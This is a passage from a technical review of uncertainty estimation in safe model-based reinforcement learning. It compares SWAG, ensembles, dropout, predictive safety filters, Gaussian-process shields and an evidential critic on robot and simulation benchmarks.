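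Simulation takes the same amount of computation with either method, since each network needs its own rollout, but SWAG must also draw the networks. If the agent checks one state at a time, drawing five networks with a million weights each takes about 100 million multiplications, while simulating 15 steps in each takes about 75 million. If it simulates from 1,000 states with the same five networks, the rollouts take 75 billion multiplications and the computation for drawing is negligible.

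SWAG's clearest advantage over an ensemble is that it can produce more networks with little computation. A constraint that requires 29 draws, as in the earlier percentile example, takes SWAG less than a billion multiplications, but an ensemble would need 29 training runs. SWAG can also draw new networks at every policy update, which an ensemble could do only by retraining. An ensemble of five networks also gives only a rough measure of spread. If the networks' predictions follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. SWAG's advantages don't help if its Gaussian omits the networks that predict danger.

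### Comparisons outside control

Maddox and colleagues originally tested SWAG on image networks and found that it did well on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar images. They compared it with dropout, a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, noisy gradient sampling, and a method that rescales the network's confidence after training. Each of these needs only one training run, so the results provide little evidence about whether one Gaussian can replace several separately trained networks.

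Later benchmarks are more favorable to ensembles. Seligmann and colleagues found that combining approximations from separate training runs improved calibration, which suggests that a single region of weight space is not enough. They also reported that ensembles failed when used to adapt large pretrained language models. The members all start from the same pretrained weights, so they may stay too close together. An agent that fine-tunes a pretrained world model could have the same problem.

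*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested whether placing a Gaussian around each member's weights improves a large ensemble. Large ensembles of ordinary networks predicted better than ensembles of Bayesian networks on data similar to the training data, but the Bayesian ensembles did better on unfamiliar data. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a safety constraint, but the benchmark did not involve a controller.

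Wicker and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison for learned dynamics. They found that SWAG gave far lower epistemic uncertainty than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This result is a serious concern for anyone using SWAG in a pessimistic constraint, even though it comes from one small control problem.

### Dropout and bootstrapping around pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues combined dropout with an ensemble to help a simulated robot avoid a moving obstacle. This is the method that Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp later used as their baseline, with 20 dropout passes through each of five bootstrapped networks. The planner chose the heading with the lowest value of

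λ_v V + 25 P + 2 t

where P is the average predicted collision probability, V its variance over the 100 predictions, and t the estimated time to the goal. Drawing the 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds on a modest processor.

The weight λ_v rose from −50,000 to 200 during training. A negative weight makes uncertain actions attractive, so the robot sought them out at first. This helped when a fixed obstacle stood close to the starting point. With a constant λ_v, 80 per cent of runs still ended in a collision after training, while the rising weight led to a better policy after about five training sessions. The method is therefore meant to make the finished policy safe, but it allows more collisions while the robot learns, so a real vehicle could not train this way.

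Lütjens and colleagues tested the robot with altered observations and recorded the variance summed over all headings. It was 0.36 in training conditions, 0.82 with noisy sensors, 1.37 without the obstacle's velocity, 1.93 when a fifth of observations were missing, and 2.41 without the obstacle's position. In three of the four altered conditions, the robot had fewer collisions than an otherwise identical one with λ_v = 0. In the fourth, with missing observations, the two had similar numbers, but the robot with λ_v = 0 took longer to reach its goal.

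The uncertainty did not rise significantly when a robot trained on cooperative obstacles met uncooperative ones. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the new behaviour may have resembled the training data, since cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when far from the robot. They also suggest that dropout may have been overconfident. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp's later comparison supports this second explanation, because the same combination of dropout and bootstrapping often gave variances close to zero in their tests. Neither study tested dropout and bootstrapping separately, so it is unclear which caused the low variances.

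### From SWAG to ensembles: CERL

The next two algorithms from the group that built LAMBDA use an ensemble instead of SWAG. The first, CERL, trains several copies of a recurrent world model and requires the policy to stay within its budget under the copy that predicts the highest cost. As and colleagues tested CERL on three Safety Gym tasks with added obstacles, using five seeds and five million steps per run. CERL stayed within the budget throughout training, while LAMBDA took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. At the end of training, LAMBDA earned slightly more reward on one task.

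The ensemble was not the only change. LAMBDA maximises the highest of its five reward estimates, but CERL's objective, as written, takes the reward from a single model. CERL also replaces the augmented Lagrangian with a logarithmic barrier. Writing Ĉ for the highest predicted cost, it maximises

Ĵ + η log(d − Ĉ)

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints a minus sign before η, which would suit a problem in which the objective is minimised.) The logarithm falls without limit as Ĉ approaches the budget d. Its derivative shows the price the agent puts on one more unit of cost:

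η / (d − Ĉ).

With η = 1 and a budget of 25, the penalty weight is 0.05 at a cost of 5, 0.2 at a cost of 20 and 2 at a cost of 24.5. It rises before the agent reaches the limit, whereas LAMBDA's multiplier rises only afterwards. CERL's optimiser also takes smaller steps near the limit so that a single update does not push the policy past it.

The barrier's logarithm is undefined when Ĉ exceeds d, so the method needs a policy that is already safe under every model. Its guarantee also assumes smooth objectives and unbiased gradients, which a learned world model does not ensure. As and colleagues attribute CERL's record to both better uncertainty estimates and the optimiser, which they believe played a crucial role. Without a run that combines SWAG with the barrier, that record is not evidence that ensembles represent the posterior better than SWAG does.

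### ActSafe's practical version

ActSafe has a version with safety proofs, which uses a Gaussian process, and a practical version for camera images. The proofs also give a number of episodes sufficient for nearly optimal behaviour, but this number is far too large to be useful. It grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

The practical version trains an ensemble of recurrent world models. At each step of a rollout, it computes the next latent state in every model, measures how much the results disagree, and continues from one of them chosen at random. It does not compute a total cost for each model and take the highest. Instead, it adds a penalty for disagreement to the cost at every step:

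Ĉ = average of the sum over t of γᵗ (c_t + λ‖σ_t‖)

where σ_t measures the disagreement and λ sets the pessimism. Suppose, ignoring the discount, that a policy has a predicted cost of 18 and the disagreement averages 0.02 over 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 10, and the total of 28 exceeds a budget of 25.

Switching models at every step has the same drawback as redrawing the weights, but the penalty largely avoids this problem because it adds up the size of the disagreement and ignores its direction. In the earlier 15-step example, a penalty of 1 per step adds 15, the same as the spread with fixed weights. However, ActSafe measures disagreement about latent states, not costs. A difference that has no effect on safety counts as much as one that determines whether the robot hits an obstacle, so λ needs tuning for each kind of task.

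ActSafe first collects data with policies that have uncertain dynamics but appear safe under the pessimistic constraint, then switches to maximising reward. As and colleagues gave every algorithm an initial period of 200,000 unrestricted steps, 4 per cent of the total, because a network with random weights cannot predict which actions are safe. After that, on Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA, CPO and a SafeDreamer variant, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The results on the four-legged robot were similar, although the box-pushing task was left out because all the baselines failed on it.

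The most informative ablation replaced the logarithmic barrier with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and kept the ensemble and the initial data. The agent then exceeded the budget during training. An ensemble was therefore not enough to make learning safe, and the optimiser probably accounts for much of the improvement over LAMBDA. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator and moved to another with different motor gearing and floor damping. Agents without the barrier and without the disagreement penalty did not always transfer safely. This supports pessimism in general, but again the researchers did not compare the ensemble with SWAG.

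Safe exploration did not always slow learning. On a task in which a cart earns a reward only for balancing its pole near the centre, ActSafe succeeded after one million steps of exploration. OPAX, an unconstrained exploration algorithm, failed after one million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, which kept the cart close to the states that earn a reward. The benefit depends on the highest rewards being inside the safe region and away from its limit.

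### Predictive safety filters

ActSafe and CERL build caution into the policy during training. A predictive safety filter instead checks every action just before the robot takes it. At each time step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that stays within the safety limits and ends in a terminal set, a group of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. It picks the sequence whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed. The robot takes only that first action before the filter searches again.

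Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build such a filter, UPSi, around an ensemble in which each network outputs a Gaussian over next states. The filter does not simulate each network separately. It restricts plans to states and actions where the networks agree, then treats their combined prediction as accurate there. With one state variable, the measure of agreement is

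G = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between networks).

G is close to 1 when the networks' predictions are similar, and the filter requires it to stay above a threshold. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the variance between networks is 0.01, G is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the variances are 4 and 1, although the predictions then differ by ten times as much. The threshold therefore limits model error relative to the noise, not relative to the distance from danger.

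Within the region of agreement, the filter predicts a set that should contain every state the noise could lead to. For one variable, the set is an interval around the predicted state, and its half-width r grows by the rule

r′ = |F| r + b + e

where F is how strongly the dynamics magnify a deviation, b is the largest possible noise, and e allows for treating curved dynamics as straight. If F = 1.1, b = 0.05 and e is negligible, the half-width reaches 0.80 after ten steps. A feedback controller that corrects deviations on the way can shrink F. At F = 0.5, the half-width never exceeds 0.1, which leaves many more plans acceptable.

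Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these sets contain all the states the real system can reach if the networks have negligible bias wherever they agree and do not underestimate the noise. The proof also assumes limits on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can curve. The condition on bias is the least likely to hold in practice. If five networks all learned the straight line for stopping distances, they would agree on 50 metres at a speed of 40 metres per second, and the filter would treat that prediction as accurate.

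In a cart-and-pole simulation with these limits known, the predicted sets contained all 100,000 trajectories. For the learning experiments, the researchers simplified the filter by dropping the feedback controller, replacing the strict sets with a Gaussian approximation, and allowing the search to violate constraints at a penalty when it found no solution. They acknowledge that these changes break the guarantee.

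The simplified filter still allowed fewer violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter on a pendulum, a cart and a simulated drone with 12 state variables. The improvement was larger on the cart and the drone, and rewards were about the same as without a filter. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that the earlier filter did worse because it allowed plans that passed through regions where the model was unreliable. However, the search converges slowly and is not yet fast enough for real-time control.

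### Gaussian-process shields

Other filters use a Gaussian process as the model, an approach sometimes called shielding because the filter stands between the policy and the system. Frauenknecht and colleagues place work by Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) in this group. Gaussian processes have a calibration guarantee under known smoothness assumptions that SWAG and ensembles lack.

The drawback is poor scaling with data. Exact calculations involve a matrix with a row and a column for every observation, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's size. A thousand transitions take on the order of a billion operations. The 25,000 transitions that Vignola and colleagues collected before training their race car would take about 16 trillion operations, and the matrix alone would take 5 gigabytes. Approximations reduce this, but the safety proof must then account for their errors.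 The guarantee also fails if the designer overestimates how smooth the system is.

### A critic that outputs its own uncertainty

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) avoids sampling. It trains a critic with fixed weights to estimate, in a single pass, both the risk of a future safety violation and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method is a form of evidential learning, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its prediction.

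The critic works with the log-odds of a violation, which it treats as a Gaussian quantity with an unknown mean and variance. It outputs four numbers: m is the best estimate of the mean, ν measures the evidence behind it, and α and β describe the unknown variance. The two quantities the robot uses are

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

If the risk or the variance is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to a safer position. For the task of inserting a USB plug, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance. Suppose the critic returns m = −1, α = 3 and β = 2. The risk is 0.27, which is below the threshold. With ν = 4, the variance is 0.25 and the robot proceeds. With ν = 2, the variance is 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over, even though the estimated risk is the same.

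Shithil and Liu compared this critic with dropout and an ensemble on a real robot arm and in simulation. The table gives results for the USB task with distracting objects and different cable layouts, which made it unlike the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe attempts the critic flagged and the share of safe attempts it passed. The last column gives the time for one prediction on the real robot.

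| Critic | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe attempts flagged | Calibration error | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.58 | 40% | 0.13 | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.64 | 43% | 0.30 | 8.2 ms |
| SEVI | 0.74 | 57% | 0.09 | 2.6 ms |

SEVI was the most accurate and the fastest of the three, but it missed 43 per cent of unsafe attempts. Its speed mattered little on this task, because the robot chose an action ten times a second and even the ensemble used only 8 of the 100 milliseconds available. Speed would matter more with a much larger network or a faster controller.

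During training on the real robot, Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events over three-hour sessions, three for each method. SEVI averaged 15, compared with 32 when it ignored uncertainty and 35 for a critic that estimated only risk. All three used the same recovery policy, so the comparison is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate prevented harm. SEVI's final policy also succeeded in 83 per cent of trials, compared with 66 per cent without uncertainty. They did not train a robot with the dropout or ensemble critic in control, so they showed SEVI's advantage over those methods only for prediction.

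The estimate may not be reliable elsewhere. Like other critics trained on their own estimates, this one can assign low uncertainty to a familiar state that leads to an unfamiliar one. Also, ν is an ordinary network output, and training penalises high values where the prediction is wrong but does not penalise them where there is no data. In one test, uncertainty fell as Shithil and Liu added training trajectories from a region where insertions often failed. This shows that the estimate responds to data as expected in that region, but does not show how it behaves in states far from all the data.

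SEVI also needs examples of failure. The researchers set its thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, and trained the recovery policy on 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from failure. Collecting such data is feasible for a USB plug but not for a car, because every failed attempt would be a crash.

### Choosing a method

For a system with a few state variables and up to a few thousand transitions, a Gaussian process is the best choice when the designer needs a guarantee and can defend the smoothness assumptions. If the model must be a small neural network and there is time for slow offline computation, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives a better posterior than any single Gaussian, but rerunning it after every few episodes would usually take too long. An engineer can also run it once on a small version of the problem to measure how far SWAG's uncertainty falls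 short.

When several copies of the world model fit easily on one processor, an ensemble of about five is a sensible default. It needs no covariance matrix or special learning rate, can cover more than one region of weight space, and has the best record of safety during learning, although that record is partly due to the optimiser. The designer should make sure the members' initial weights are not too similar and check that the members disagree in states the agent has never visited. Ensembles are also a safer choice than SWAG when data are very scarce, because SWAG sometimes fails to produce a usable Gaussian from 30 examples.

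A single Gaussian makes more sense than an ensemble when the designer can train only once, or when the model is large and already trained. A last-layer Laplace approximation needs no further training, and SWAG needs only a short continuation of training. A single Gaussian is also preferable when the constraint requires dozens of sampled networks. If the designer can train a few times and also needs many samples, MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian to each run, but it stores 22 vectors per run and nobody has established how it performs in a safety constraint.

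Dropout is hard to recommend unless the network already uses it and the designer can test its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar states. An evidential critic suits a robot that must decide quickly, can tolerate some failures during data collection and has a reliable way to recover. If no violation is acceptable, either critic would need a separate safeguard that works even when the network is wrong.
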